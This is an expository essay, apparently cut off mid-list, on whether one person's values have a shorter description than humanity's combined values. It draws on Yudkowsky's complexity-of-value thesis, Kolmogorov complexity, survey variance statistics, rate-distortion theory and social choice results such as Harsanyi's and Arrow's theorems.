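# Is one person's value system simpler than humanity's combined values?

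## The question and the ideas it needs

Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people would want, often argue that human values are too complex to write down. This matters because a highly capable system that pursues a badly stated goal may do great harm. But the phrase "human values" doesn't specify whose values. Each person's *value system* consists of the things they care about for their own sake and how they trade those things off against one another. The world's roughly eight billion people have different value systems. Human values could be complex because each person's values are, or each person's could be fairly simple and the complexity could come from combining many that conflict.

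The question has two intuitive answers. One is that a single person's values must be simpler, because a population's values include those of all its members, as well as their disagreements. The other is that one person's values are nearly as complex as everyone's combined, because people have similar brains and bodies, grow up in families, and fear many of the same things. If most of what it takes to describe one person's values also describes their neighbour's, then the first person's description makes up most of the combined description, and each further person adds a few corrections.

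The answer depends largely on what "combined values" means. It can mean a complete list of all value systems, a statistical distribution of them, their average, or the result of a vote. An average may well be simpler than any of the value systems that went into it because, unlike a complete list, it doesn't have to contain each of them.

### The complexity-of-value thesis

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI alignment, gave the claim its best-known form in *Complexity of value* (2016), an article for the online encyclopedia Arbital. He argues that if programmers must finish an AI's goals in advance, and the AI gets no more advice from people once it runs, those goals would need to contain a large amount of data for the AI to do the right things. Any goal short enough to state in a few lines would, he argues, lead to unacceptable outcomes. The thesis does not exclude what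 Yudkowsky calls "meta" solutions, such as an AI that goes on learning from people or asks them when it is unsure.

The thesis adds to the older orthogonality thesis, according to which an AI of any level of intelligence can have almost any goal, including making as many paperclips as possible. If that is true, intelligence alone will not make an AI good. The orthogonality thesis leaves open whether a good goal is as easy to program as a paperclip goal. Yudkowsky argues that it is not, based on three sub-propositions.

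*Intrinsic complexity* is the proposition that value consists of many independent facts that no single simple rule generates. Yudkowsky illustrates it with an imaginary conversation in which a programmer tries to explain worthwhile happiness to an AI. The AI first proposes filling the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. When corrected, it proposes a human brain with a wire in its pleasure center, and then a human in a perfect simulation. The programmer then has to explain that relationships should be real, and the AI asks what makes a relationship good. Each answer gives the AI new information because the earlier answers didn't imply it.

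Perhaps all these facts do follow from some elegant principle that nobody has found yet. Jeremy Bentham thought that everything of value came down to pleasure. *Incompressibility* is the proposition that such reductions fail, and Yudkowsky expects them to fail because of a counting argument. There are few short programs, so most long strings have no short program that produces them. Of all strings 1,000 bytes long, fewer than one in 10^23 will compress to 990 bytes. But the argument holds for strings picked at random, and evolution and upbringing do not produce values at random. Yudkowsky concedes that there is no general proof against every simple proposal, only a strong prior expectation that each will fail.

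*Fragility* is the idea that a small error in specifying a value may lose all of it. If 1,000 bytes specify worthwhile happiness exactly, Yudkowsky thinks an AI with 950 of them may achieve none of the value, rather than 95% of it. The missing 50 bytes could be the ones that require somebody conscious to enjoy the happiness.

These ideas rest on a contrast between values and factual reasoning. Evolution selected humans for finding fruit and avoiding snakes, but the ability it produced also works on planetary orbits, because good reasoning about facts has a small core, which is to prefer hypotheses that are simple and that fit the evidence. Yudkowsky thinks values have no such core, so an AI that behaves well on three kinds of moral problem may fail on a fourth.

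### Whose values the thesis is about

To aid intuition, Yudkowsky borrows a list of intrinsic goods, or things good for their own sake, that the philosopher William Frankena published in 1973. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002), it is among the most comprehensive lists proposed. It includes friendship, knowledge, health, beauty, freedom, adventure, a just distribution of goods, a good reputation and about a dozen other headings. Almost any philosopher who has written about what is intrinsically good will find their answer somewhere on the list. The most conspicuous omission is the value that some people see in wilderness and in animal species.

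Yudkowsky argues that the items do not reduce to each other. A weak AI that pursued only happiness might give people a little more freedom, since freedom tends to make them happier. A powerful one could produce more happiness in other ways, such as by creating a very large number of brains set to maximum happiness, and would have no use for freedom. So someone who wants freedom in the future has to ask for it separately.

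But Frankena's list pools the values of many people. Yudkowsky introduces it as what "many cultures and people" seem to value, and it is long partly because it covers philosophers who disagree with each other. Hedonists such as Bentham and Henry Sidgwick held that pleasure is the only intrinsic good, so their own lists would have one item, though they may have cared about other things in daily life. The length of Frankena's list is therefore weak evidence about the length of any one person's.

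In the conversation about happiness, the AI questions a single programmer about that programmer's own wishes, and the questions do not run out. If the example is realistic, one person is enough to produce the difficulty. A commenter on Arbital's *Complexity of value* went further, claiming that even if everyone were certain of wanting only as much diamond as possible, people would still not be ready to commit irrevocably to one written specification of that wish. On this view, a problem of specification remains even when everyone agrees on the goal.

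In stating the thesis, Yudkowsky writes of "right things", "value" and what "we" want, but leaves open whether the standard is one person's, everyone's, or something independent of both. This ambiguity hardly affects the warning to programmers against short goals, but it matters a good deal to anyone who hopes to make the problem easier by aiming an AI at one person instead of at humanity.

### Description length

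Complexity here means *description length*, the number of bits in the shortest computer program that outputs a thing. It is also called Kolmogorov complexity, after the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov. If a bus leaves every ten minutes from six in the morning until midnight, its timetable has 109 entries, and one line of code can print them all. A timetable of 109 irregular departures is just as long on paper, but the program that prints it has to contain more or less the whole timetable.

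A second bus route might follow the same irregular timetable, except that its last three buses leave five minutes later. Anyone who has the first timetable then needs only a short note to get the second. People's values may be similar in this way. The *shared part* of a value system is the part of its description common to nearly all people, and the *individual remainder* is whatever else is needed to describe one particular person's values. The two opening thoughts differ mainly on how large the remainders are compared with the shared part.

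The number of items on a list is a poor guide to this measure. "Happiness" is one word, but the imaginary AI needed a great many bits to understand it. Measuring values also requires a tolerance, because nobody's preference for freedom over safety is exact to ten decimal places. And the mathematical definition ignores how long the program takes to run. Yudkowsky mentions a very short program that might find human values by replaying entire evolutionary histories until something like humanity appeared. He excludes it because it would need an absurd amount of computing and would create and discard billions of thinking beings. The thesis is therefore about short descriptions that somebody could find and acceptably use.

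Noise also adds to description length. A record of a thousand coin tosses, for example, takes about a thousand bits. If a person rates honesty at 8 on Monday and 6 on Friday for no reason, a program that reproduces both answers must be longer than one that reproduces a steady 7, and the extra bits don't describe the person's values. Anyone who wants to learn about value systems from people's answers has to remove this noise first.

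### What a single answer contains

Nobody can search for the shortest program that outputs a person's values, so psychologists and political scientists use a cruder approach and study how people's answers vary. Suppose many people rate how important loyalty is to them, from 0 to 10, and do so several times. The average rating is 7. Maria usually gives a 9, but today she has quarrelled with a friend and gives an 8. Her answer has three parts: 7 for what people share about the item, plus 2 for her stable difference from the average, minus 1 for the occasion. To separate these parts, a researcher has to ask more than one person, each more than once. After a single round of questions, the researcher can't tell Maria's lasting attachment to loyalty from her passing mood.

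Honekopp (2006), in *Once more*, applied this kind of split to ratings of facial attractiveness to measure how much taste differs between people. Experts had given the impression that people largely share one standard. Honekopp traced this to a misreading of Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that shows how reliable a group's average rating is. Alpha rises with the size of the group, so a hundred raters whose ratings correlate at only 0.1 with one another still yield an alpha of about 0.92. Honekopp found that private and shared taste contributed about equally to the ratings. Anyone who treats a reliable group average as evidence that individuals agree can make the same mistake.

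For a single question, the standard summary is the *intraclass correlation*. Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, set out the simplest model behind it, in which a score is the population's mean, plus the person's deviation from that mean, plus a deviation for that particular measurement. *Between-person variance* is the variance of the personal deviations, in other words how much people differ in their stable answers. *Within-person variance* is the variance of the deviations from one measurement to the next. The intraclass correlation is then

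between-person variance / (between-person variance + within-person variance).

Suppose three people rate the importance of freedom twice. Ann answers 9 and then 7, Ben 4 and then 6, and Carla 3 and then 1. Each person's two answers have a variance of 2, so the within-person variance is 2. The three people's averages are 8, 5 and 2, which have a variance of 9. Part of that 9 is chance, because averaging only two answers doesn't remove all the within-person variation. Subtracting half the within-person variance, or 1, corrects for this and leaves a between-person variance of 8. The intraclass correlation is therefore 8/(8 + 2), or 0.8, which means that most of the variation in these answers reflects lasting differences between Ann, Ben and Carla.

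Suppose the three people were closer together, with Ann answering 7 and 5, Ben 4 and 6, and Carla 5 and 3. Each is as steady as before, but their averages are now 6, 5 and 4. The variance of those averages is 1, and the correction removes all of it, so the intraclass correlation is zero. A low correlation can therefore mean either that people are fickle or that they agree with each other, and we can tell which only by looking separately at the variance within people and the variance between them.

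The formula doesn't include the population's mean. If everyone gives "not being tortured" a 10 on every occasion, that question adds no variance of either kind, however many bits it would take to explain to a machine what torture is. Such statistics measure differences, so they bear on the individual remainder but don't measure the size of the shared part.

In *Decomposing Public Opinion Variation into Ideology, Idiosyncrasy, and Instability* (2018), Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan reanalysed a survey in which Americans answered 13 questions on policies such as taxes, abortion and gun control. The survey covered 1,137 people in January 2014 and 513 of them again in late February. On average, 45% of the variation on an issue was instability, meaning differences that did not last from one round to the next. Ideology, measured as a single left-right score for each person, accounted for 14%,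 and other stable views, which this score could not predict, accounted for 42%.

A left-right score keeps the description short, because one number per person gives some information about all 13 answers. Yet it captured only about a quarter of what was stable in people's differences, and a second score raised ideology's share only from 14% to 24%. The rest had to be described issue by issue. State legislators were much easier to summarise, with ideology's share at 55%. Opinions on taxes are not values held for their own sake, so the figures do not carry over directly to values, but they are evidence against the idea that one or two numbers could describe how an ordinary person differs from the average.

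### Two meanings of within-person variation

Psychologists use "variation within a person" in two senses, which Vaughan and Birney (2023) distinguish for intelligence tests in *Within-Individual Variation in Cognitive Performance Is Not Noise*. Someone may do well on vocabulary and badly on spatial puzzles in the same sitting, or do well on the puzzles one week and badly the next. The within-person variance in the formula above includes only the second kind, which is change on one measure over several occasions.

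Vaughan and Birney also distinguish slow change over years from fluctuation over days or weeks, and for values the difference is large. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* covers 10,860 people over 11 years and scores each value relative to the person's other values. The intraclass correlations run from 0.45 for hedonism to 0.59 for conformity, so about half of the variance is within persons. People marry, fall ill and retire over 11 years, so some of that within-person variance must be real change in what they value rather than noise.

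A person's *value profile* is the relative importance he or she gives to each of a set of values, and its spread is how much those ratings differ from one another at one time. Someone who rates security at 9 and adventure at 2 in both January and June has a wide spread but no within-person variance, because the ratings haven't changed. Spread is also different from complexity. A strict hedonist, who gives all the weight to pleasure, has the widest possible spread, and a person who weighs ten values equally has none, yet either value system can be described in one line. A value system needs a long description when its weights are uneven and depend on the case, as with someone who puts friendship before honesty when a friend has a bad haircut but honesty before friendship when testifying in court.

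## How many bits one person and a population need

Some results from information theory limit how much one person's values and a population's can differ in complexity. These results hold for descriptions of anything, so they apply whatever people value.

K(x) is the description length of x, and K(x given y) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when it receives y as free input. For the two irregular bus timetables in the earlier example, K(second timetable) is large but K(second timetable given the first) is small.

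### The list of everyone

Imagine a file that contains the value system of every living person, about 8.3 billion entries according to the news agency IPS's *Planet Earth’s Increasing Population of 8 Billion* (2026). Anyone who has a program that prints this file can turn it into a program that prints a single entry, by adding the entry's position and an instruction to print nothing else. The position takes 33 bits, because 33 binary digits are enough to number about 8.6 billion entries. So, apart from a small constant for the extra instruction,

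K(one person) ≤ K(full list) + 33.

Describing a member of a finite set takes at most as many bits as describing the set, plus the base-2 logarithm of the set's size (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008, *Algorithmic Information Theory*). Even the most complicated values of any person on the full list can therefore be only about 33 bits more complex than the list itself. If "humanity's combined values" means this list, then one person's values can't be noticeably more complex than humanity's.

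They could still be nearly as complex. A program for the list can contain the shared part once, followed by each person's individual remainder, so

K(full list) ≤ shared part + sum of all individual remainders,

apart from some bookkeeping that marks where one remainder ends and the next begins. If the remainders are tiny, eight billion of them may still add up to a lot, and it is this sum that separates the list from a single entry.

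Grünwald and Vitányi credit Peter Gács with the proof that, up to a constant, K(Ann and Ben together) equals K(Ann) plus K(Ben given the shortest program for Ann), so Ben adds only the information about him that Ann's program doesn't supply. Ann's description saves as many bits on Ben's as Ben's saves on Ann's, even if one of them has much more complicated values.

### When a distribution is simpler than its members

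A distribution records how common each possible value system is, but not who holds it. An average or a vote result contains even less information. A program for a distribution takes a value system as input and outputs its probability to any requested precision.

Such a program can be much shorter than a description of a typical member. A program that prints every string of 1,000 binary digits needs only the number 1,000 and a loop that counts. But most of those strings have no description much shorter than themselves, by the counting argument that Yudkowsky uses for incompressibility.

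The cosmologist Max Tegmark applied this idea to physics in *Does the universe in fact contain almost no information?* (1996), which argued that the universe as a whole may have a very short description even though the part any observer sees looks enormously complicated. A uniform distribution between 0 and 1 takes one line to define, but a number picked from it almost always has endless digits with no pattern. *Many Worlds in Context* (2009) adds that the set of all solutions to Einstein's field equations is simpler than a particular solution.

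All of this is consistent with the 33-bit limit. A set is much simpler than its members only if it is vast and its membership follows a simple rule. For example, there are 2^1000 strings of 1,000 binary digits, so picking one out takes an index of about 1,000 bits, which accounts for nearly all of that string's complexity. The people alive today meet neither condition, because they are far too few and no simple rule picks them out from all the people who might have existed. A distribution can be much simpler than one person because it describes possible people without specifying which of them exist.

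Not every distribution is simple, though. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* considers one that puts all its probability on a single complicated string. Anyone with a program for this distribution can recover the string by trying candidates until one has probability 1, so the distribution must be at least as complex as the string. The same reasoning applies to a population whose members share a large part of their values. A program that gives the probabilities of complete value systems can also be used to recover the shared part, so it must contain that part in some form. Tegmark's random numbers are a poor model of people because they have nothing in common beyond lying between 0 and 1.

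The *entropy* of a distribution is roughly the average number of bits needed to identify one member to somebody who already has the distribution. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) gives a theorem that the average complexity of a member is at least the entropy and at most the entropy plus the complexity of the distribution, up to a constant. So if people differ from each other in a great many ways, the average person's values must be complex. But complex individual values don't imply that people differ, because a population of identical people has an entropy of zero no matter how complex each person's values are.

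### A worked count

The following figures are invented. Suppose the shared part of human values, which includes what happiness, honesty and freedom are, takes 1,000,000 bits to describe to a computer. Suppose also that people differ only in how much weight they give to each of 19 values. Four bits can specify one of 16 levels, so a person's weights take 19 × 4 = 76 bits.

A program might describe the distribution of weights in the population with 19 averages, 19 variances and the 171 correlations between pairs of values. These 209 parameters take 2,090 bits at 10 bits each.

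The full list has to record everybody's weights. A program that contains the distribution can shorten the list by giving short codes to common weights and long codes to rare ones, as Morse code does with letters. Suppose this cuts the average code length from 4 bits per weight to 2, which comes to 38 bits per person.

| What the program describes | Bits beyond the shared part | Total if the shared part is 1,000,000 bits | Total if the shared part is 1,000 bits |
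|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 76 | 1,000,076 | 1,076 |
| The distribution | 2,090 | 1,002,090 | 3,090 |
| The full list | about 320 billion | about 320 billion | about 320 billion |

How much simpler one person's values are than the distribution of values across humanity depends on the size of the shared part. With the large shared part, the distribution takes only 0.2% more bits than one person, so somebody who could write down one person's values would have nearly everything needed to describe how values vary across humanity. With the small shared part, the distribution takes almost three times as many bits as one person, even though people differ from each other exactly as much in both cases.

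The full list is enormous in both cases, partly because it records who holds which values. A list of the value systems in no particular order would be several times shorter, but with these figures it would still take tens of billions of bits. The code based on the distribution saves 38 bits a person but adds 2,090 bits of its own, so it shortens the total only when there are more than 55 people.

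In this example, the distribution could also be simpler than a person. If all 19 weights had the same average and variance, and no correlations, two parameters would describe the whole pattern. The distribution would then take 1,000,020 bits, 56 fewer than the individual. This difference is in the direction Tegmark describes, but it is tiny compared with the shared part of a million bits.

### How large the shared part might be

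Nobody has measured the shared part. The online post *Kolomogorov complexity of human values* roughly estimates human values at between 10^8 and 10^12 bytes. The upper figure comes from imagining about a hundred long textbooks on each of a hundred subjects, such as medicine and sociology. The lower figure comes from what zookeepers and parents seem to need to learn. But most of a medical textbook is about how bodies work, and a person can care about health without knowing any of it. The estimate therefore better describes how much information an AI might need to look after people competently than how long anyone's value system is.

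The post also points out that K(values given the internet) is much smaller than K(values), meaning that values take far fewer bits to specify to a system that already has a snapshot of the internet. The two totals in the table can therefore describe the same people. A computer with no information about humans would need the whole million bits, while one that already had a large amount of human writing might need only a thousand to point to the relevant parts. For the second computer, the differences between people make up a larger fraction of what remains to be specified.

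Commenters on *value learning needs a low dimensional bottleneck*, another online post, disagreed about whether language models give evidence that values have few dimensions. One thought they do, because a few directions in a model's internal activity seem to control whether it behaves badly across very different tasks. Another replied that a position along such a direction means something only because the model already understands goodness. Models probably have a direction for "elephant" too, this commenter argued, but nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending it one 16-bit number.

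The reply seems right. The 76-bit figure in the worked example is small for the same reason, since a weight on "freedom" is useful only to a program that already contains an account of freedom. The first commenter then offered a looser limit of 8 gigabytes for a decent approximation of goodness, because some models that represent goodness reasonably well fit into that size along with everything else they have learned. This limit is about 64,000 times the million bits assumed above, so it leaves plenty of room for complex values.

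### Choosing a tolerance

An exact weight would take infinitely many bits to describe, as does an arbitrary real number (Cover and Thomas, 1991, *Rate Distortion Theory*). A finite answer requires a tolerance for error, and therefore some measure of how far a description is from the truth.

In *Rate Distortion and Denoising of Individual Data Using Kolmogorov complexity*, Vereshchagin and Vitányi define the description length of a single object, to a given tolerance, as the complexity of the simplest approximation within that distance of the object. They stress that choosing a distance measure usually means choosing which features matter. A good measure for sound recordings, for example, gives little weight to frequencies that nobody can hear.

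For values, a natural way to measure error is on a rating scale, where describing a 7 as a 6 is a small mistake. But an AI's goal matters because of the outcome the AI would bring about, and the size of an error can be a poor guide to its effect. Cover and Thomas mention that shifting a speech recording slightly in time produces a large squared error, though it sounds the same to a listener. In Yudkowsky's example on Arbital of happiness with nobody conscious to enjoy it, by contrast, a small omission from the text leads to a total loss in the outcome. Bit counts based on questionnaire errors may therefore be far too low for an AI's goal.

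Accuracy also doesn't always improve steadily as a description gets longer. Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove that the trade-off between length and error can take almost any shape for an individual object, under mild conditions on the distance used to measure error. A description of half the full length captures most of what matters about some objects and very little about others. This result is consistent with values being fragile in Yudkowsky's sense, but doesn't imply that they are.

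### Why variance is not complexity

Surveys measure how much people's answers vary, and it is tempting to treat a large variance as a sign of complexity. Cover and Thomas derive the actual relation for a quantity that follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve:

bits per dimension = ½ log₂(variance / tolerated error).

The tolerated error here is the average squared difference allowed between the true figure and its description. If the variance is no larger than this, the description needs no bits, because the population's average describes everyone well enough.

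Suppose people rate a value from 0 to 10 with a variance of 4, and the tolerated mean squared error is 0.25, which corresponds to being off by about half a point. The variance is 16 times the tolerated error, so each person's rating takes 2 bits. If the variance doubles to 8, each rating needs only 2.5 bits, and the variance has to quadruple to add one full bit. By contrast, a new value with the same variance and no correlation with the old one adds a full 2 bits per person. The program must also describe the new value, which may take far more. How many uncorrelated values people differ on is an empirical question.

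For 19 uncorrelated values of this kind, describing each person takes 38 bits beyond the shared part and the distribution. Doubling the variance of all 19 would raise this to 47.5 bits. If the shared part were a million bits, this large increase in disagreement would add fewer than ten bits per person.

A population with a larger variance can even have a shorter description. If opinion is polarised, with half the population rating a value at 0 and the other half at 10, the variance is 25, the highest possible on this scale. Yet one bit describes each person's rating exactly. Describing the bell-shaped population, which had a variance of only 4, took two bits per person and still left some error.

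Correlations also shorten the description. The standard method, restated in *On the Gaussian-Quadratic Rate-Distortion Function for Vector Sources with Individual Distortion Constraints* (2026), is to replace correlated quantities with uncorrelated combinations and apply the formula to each. Two uncorrelated values that each have a variance of 4 need 4 bits in total. If their correlation is 0.9, the two combinations have variances of 7.6 and 0.4 and need about 2.8 bits in total. At a correlation of 0.95, the smaller variance falls to 0.2, which is below the tolerated error, so one number is enough to describe both values.

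The formula gives a limit that codes approach only when they describe many people at once. If a code has one bit for a single person's rating, the best option is to record whether the rating is above or below average, which leaves an error of 36% of the variance, compared with 25% under the formula. So the formula slightly understates the number of bits needed to describe one person alone.

It can also use the variances from repeated surveys. One reasonable tolerance is the within-person variance, since a more precise description would record passing moods. In the earlier example of Ann, Ben and Carla, the between-person variance was 8 and the within-person variance was 2. In a large population with the same variances, their ratio would be 4 and each person's rating would take 1 bit to describe.

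### Limits on what anyone can know about K

No program can compute K for every string. If one could, another program could use it to search all strings in order and print the first whose complexity is at least a billion bits. This second program would contain only the method for computing K, a search loop and the number one billion, which together would take far less than a billion bits if the method is of ordinary length. It would then print a string that, by definition, no program shorter than a billion bits can print. For a longer method, a larger number leads to the same contradiction.

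People can find upper limits on a value system's complexity, because the complexity is no greater than the length of any description they write. Failing to find a shorter description doesn't prove that none exists. Grünwald and Vitányi also show that any sound system of axioms can prove only finitely many strings to be incompressible. Even if some long specification of human values has no shorter equivalent, it may therefore be impossible to prove this. So the lack of a general proof that values are incompressible isn't strong evidence that they are compressible.

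In practice, researchers often use ordinary compression software as a substitute for K. de Rooij and Vitányi did this in *Approximating Rate-Distortion Graphs of Individual Data* and found that lossy compression removed noise well from several kinds of data. Grünwald and Vitányi consider the substitute sound for many compressors and most strings of interest. An online notebook, also called *Algorithmic Information Theory*, says that programs such as gzip do not approximate K at all. For example, a short program can generate the binary digits of π, but gzip barely compresses them. If human values followed from some hidden principle, a compressor could miss it in the same way.

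K also depends on the programming language. A program in one language can run in another with a translator added, so the two description lengths of any object differ by at most the length of a translator. Theorists usually ignore this constant because it doesn't grow with the object. But it matters when descriptions are short, and Grünwald and Vitányi warn that stating a single object's complexity as a definite figure "is not very meaningful". If translators between two languages take several thousand bits, switching languages could reverse the comparison of 1,076 bits for one person with 3,090 for the distribution. No reasonable change of language would close the gap between a million bits and 320 billion.

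### Random errors and real exceptions

Suppose someone answers 1,000 questions that each set honesty against friendship. If honesty wins every time, one line of code can print the whole record. If friendship wins in 100 cases scattered without a pattern, the program also has to store where those cases are, which takes about 470 bits.

Whether those bits describe the person's values depends on how the exceptions came about. If the person ticked the wrong boxes through carelessness, the phrase "always honesty, with a tenth of the answers wrong at random" contains everything worth knowing. Grünwald and Vitányi compare this kind of description to sending a picture of rain by telling the receiver that it shows rain and letting them place the drops. If the person had a separate reason for each of the 100 exceptions, all 470 bits describe what that person cares about. If the person favours friendship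 only when nothing but hurt feelings is at stake, one extra rule replaces the list of exceptions, provided the program also has the text of the questions.

As with Maria's rating of loyalty, we need a second round of questions to tell the careless person from the one with 100 separate reasons. The exceptions of the person with reasons will recur, while only about ten of the careless person's hundred errors will recur by chance. Describing both rounds takes nearly 940 bits for the careless person, but only about 470 bits and an instruction to print the answers twice for the person with stable reasons.

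Vague questions obscure this difference. If a survey asks how important honesty is, someone may think of a courtroom on Monday and a friend's haircut on Friday, and give different answers. The change shows up as within-person variance, just as careless answers would, even though the person may have a stable view of each situation. High within-person variance therefore doesn't prove that a person's values are simple and noisy.

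A description can become much longer if each person's weights consistently differ between situations. Suppose each person in the worked example had a separate set of 19 weights for each of ten kinds of situation, with no rule connecting the sets. One person would then need 760 bits beyond the shared part instead of 76. A distribution that recorded every average, variance and correlation among these 190 weights would need 18,335 parameters, or 183,350 bits. Even with a shared part of a million bits, the population's description would now be about 18% longer than one person's. But if everyone's weights shifted in the same way between a haircut and a courtroom, the shared part could include that shift once, adding the same number of bits to one person's description as to the population's.

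## What combining values does to their complexity

The full list and the distribution both preserve people's differences, but neither is a goal. If Ann would give up some safety for more freedom and Ben would not, recording both preferences doesn't determine what an AI should do. Somebody has to choose a rule, such as adding up utilities or holding a vote, that turns many value systems into one ranking of outcomes. Even Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal to act on what people would want if they knew more and thought better, needs such a rule.

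Most rules of this kind are short programs, which limits how much complexity they can add. Apart from a small constant,

K(result) ≤ K(full list) + K(rule).

Many rules also ignore who holds which values, as an election count does. These rules need only the distribution of values, so in the worked example, describing their results takes at most a little more than the distribution's 2,090 bits beyond the shared part. One person's values took 76 bits beyond the shared part, and a combined result may take more or fewer than that, depending on the rule and on how people differ.

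### Adding up utilities

The best-known argument for adding people's utilities comes from the economist John Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). Utility here is a number derived from a person's choices between gambles. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) gives an example. Suppose Ann likes bananas best, with a utility of 1, and coconuts least, with a utility of 0. If she is indifferent between an apple and a gamble with a 60% chance of a banana and a 40% chance of a coconut, an apple has a utility of 0.6 for her.

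Greaves's *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* sets out the theorem's three premises. First, each person's ranking of gambles obeys the axioms of expected utility theory, so it orders gambles by the average utility of their possible outcomes, weighted by probability. Second, the overall ranking, of what is better all things considered, obeys the same axioms. Third, if one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. Together, these premises imply that the overall ranking orders gambles by a weighted sum of individual utilities.

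Ann and Ben both like bananas best and coconuts least. If a coconut has a utility of 0 and a banana has a utility of 1, an apple has a utility of 0.6 for Ann and a strawberry has a utility of 0.5 for Ben. The proof compares two coin tosses. In the first, heads gives Ann an apple and Ben a strawberry, while tails gives them both coconuts. In the second, heads gives Ann an apple and Ben a coconut, while tails gives Ann a coconut and Ben a strawberry. Each person has the same chances in both tosses, so the tosses must be equally good overall. If two coconuts count as zero, the value of giving Ann an apple and Ben a strawberry must therefore equal the sum of the values of the two outcomes in the second toss. With equal weights of one half, that is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.55, on a scale where two bananas count as 1.

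The weights are hard to set because, as Greaves notes, a person's choices fix these utilities only up to a choice of unit and zero point. Ann's numbers multiplied by ten describe her choices just as well, but give her ten times the influence on the sum. Kenneth Arrow, another economist, thought adding different people's utilities made no sense at all, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014). Harsanyi held that a rational and impartial person must act as if such comparisons were possible, even when the facts cannot settle them. Philosophers still disagree about whether his theorem assumes these comparisons, implies them or, as Gustafsson and Kowalczyk hold, does neither.

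Amartya Sen raised a separate objection, that utilities derived from gambles reflect people's attitudes to risk, so their sum need not be a sum of well-being. According to Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018), this led him to regard the theorem as hardly relevant to ethics. If utility is the square root of well-being, two people with five units of well-being each have a higher total utility than one with ten and one with none, though total well-being is the same. Greaves replies that "well-being" had no exact numerical meaning before decision theory supplied one, which would make the dispute largely verbal.

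Adding up people's utilities need not produce something more complex than one person's utility, even if each of 8.3 billion people is weighted differently. Suppose, as in the worked example, that each person's utility is a set of 19 weights on the same 19 values. Any weighted sum of these utilities is also a set of 19 weights. Raising Ann's influence only changes those numbers, so the dispute over comparing people affects which sum is right but has little effect on the length of its description.

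### When an average is simple and when it is not

Averaging people's ratings ranks outcomes the same way as adding them, because the average is the sum divided by the number of people. Suppose Ann rates freedom at 9, security at 3 and kindness at 6, while Ben rates them at 3, 9 and 6. Their average is 6 for all three, which takes fewer words to state than either person's ratings. In a large population, independent deviations cancel almost completely in the average. If the variance between people is 4, the average of 1,000 randomly chosen people typically lies within about 0.06 points of the population's average.

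At four bits per weight, one person's 19 weights take 76 bits. The average of many people's weights takes at most that many, and fewer if the averaged weights are nearly equal. The average is no more complex than a typical person's values, but it may be more complex than some people's. A strict hedonist's values fit on one line, for example, while the average of hedonists' and ascetics' values may not.

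If people care about different particular things, the average of everyone's values is far more complex than any one person's. Suppose each of the world's 8.3 billion people gives half of all weight to shared values and half to something nobody else cares about, such as a song their grandfather wrote or the oak behind their house. If it takes 100 bits to identify each of these things, describing one person's values takes 100 bits beyond the shared part. Describing the average takes 830 billion bits beyond the shared part, because it has to include all of these things.

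Rounding away the oaks would delete half of everything people care about, even though each oak has only about one part in 17 billion of the average's total weight. An AI with the rounded goal might cut down every oak for a slight gain in something on the shared list. The tolerance for rounding error therefore has to apply to the total loss, and by that standard the long description is necessary.

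Not every personal attachment makes the average of people's values longer to describe. Most children have a few people who love them more than any other child. Adding up these loyalties gives most children similar weights, and "every child matters" is shorter than a parent's value system, which has to single out one child. Unequal weights may still follow a rule, such as giving weight to whatever each person's family has made, and an AI that knew the relevant facts could then fill in the details. So the average becomes vastly longer only if the attachments follow no rule much shorter than a list of them. Nobody has measured how much of what people value fits no such rule.

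Research on national cultures relies on averages, too. In surveys, people in the same country differ widely in their values, so it's doubtful that a national average describes anything they share. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz defended averaging in *Rethinking the Concept and Measurement of Societal Culture in Light of Empirical Findings* (2014). He argued that averaging many people's values removes personal influences, such as genes, upbringing and experience, and leaves what their culture encourages in all of them. In his view, culture exists outside individuals, in the expectations and institutions they live among, so citizens can share a culture without having the same values.

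The argument works well for differences in how much weight people give a value. If one person rates tradition two points higher because of a devout grandmother and another rates it two points lower because of a harsh school, the two influences cancel in the average. But a questionnaire gives everyone the same items, so it can only record differences of this kind. The owner of the oak can only rate "protecting nature" a little higher, and the oak never enters the data. A national average is therefore short partly because of the questionnaire.

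Schwartz can average out personal influences, since one family's oak isn't part of a country's culture. But this makes the average a worse summary of what the citizens care about, because those influences are the source of much that matters to them. And if culture lies outside individuals, a simple culture is not evidence that its members have simple values.

### Majorities without a ranking

Voting avoids the problem of comparing scales because it uses only each person's ranking of the options. But the combined result may not be a ranking. Suppose three people rank three priorities for their town.

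| Person | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | freedom | security | equality |
| Ben | security | equality | freedom |
| Carla | equality | freedom | security |

Suppose three people in a town, Ann, Ben and Carla, each rank freedom, security and equality. Ann and Carla prefer freedom to security, and Ann and Ben prefer security to equality. If the majority had a consistent ranking, it would also prefer freedom to equality. But Ben and Carla prefer equality to freedom, so the majority's preferences form a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. Each person has a best option, but the majority has none, because whatever the town chooses, two of the three would prefer something else.

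A cycle also lengthens the description. Ranking 20 options takes about 61 bits, because there are about 2^61 possible orders. A complete record of the majority's preferences has to cover all 190 pairs of options. If those preferences formed a ranking, 61 bits would again be enough, but the mathematician David McGarvey proved in 1953 that majorities can produce any pattern of wins and losses, which for 20 options requires fewer than 400 voters. Most of these patterns have no description much shorter than 190 bits, so describing a majority's preferences can take about three times as many bits as describing any one voter's. Recording only the winner takes five bits.

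Arrow showed that the trouble isn't specific to majority voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* states his theorem for any choice among more than two options. No rule for combining individual rankings can meet all of these conditions:

- It accepts every possible combination of individual rankings.
- It always produces a ranking, possibly with ties.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the combined ranking.
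- The combined ranking of any two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- There is no person whose strict preferences always prevail.

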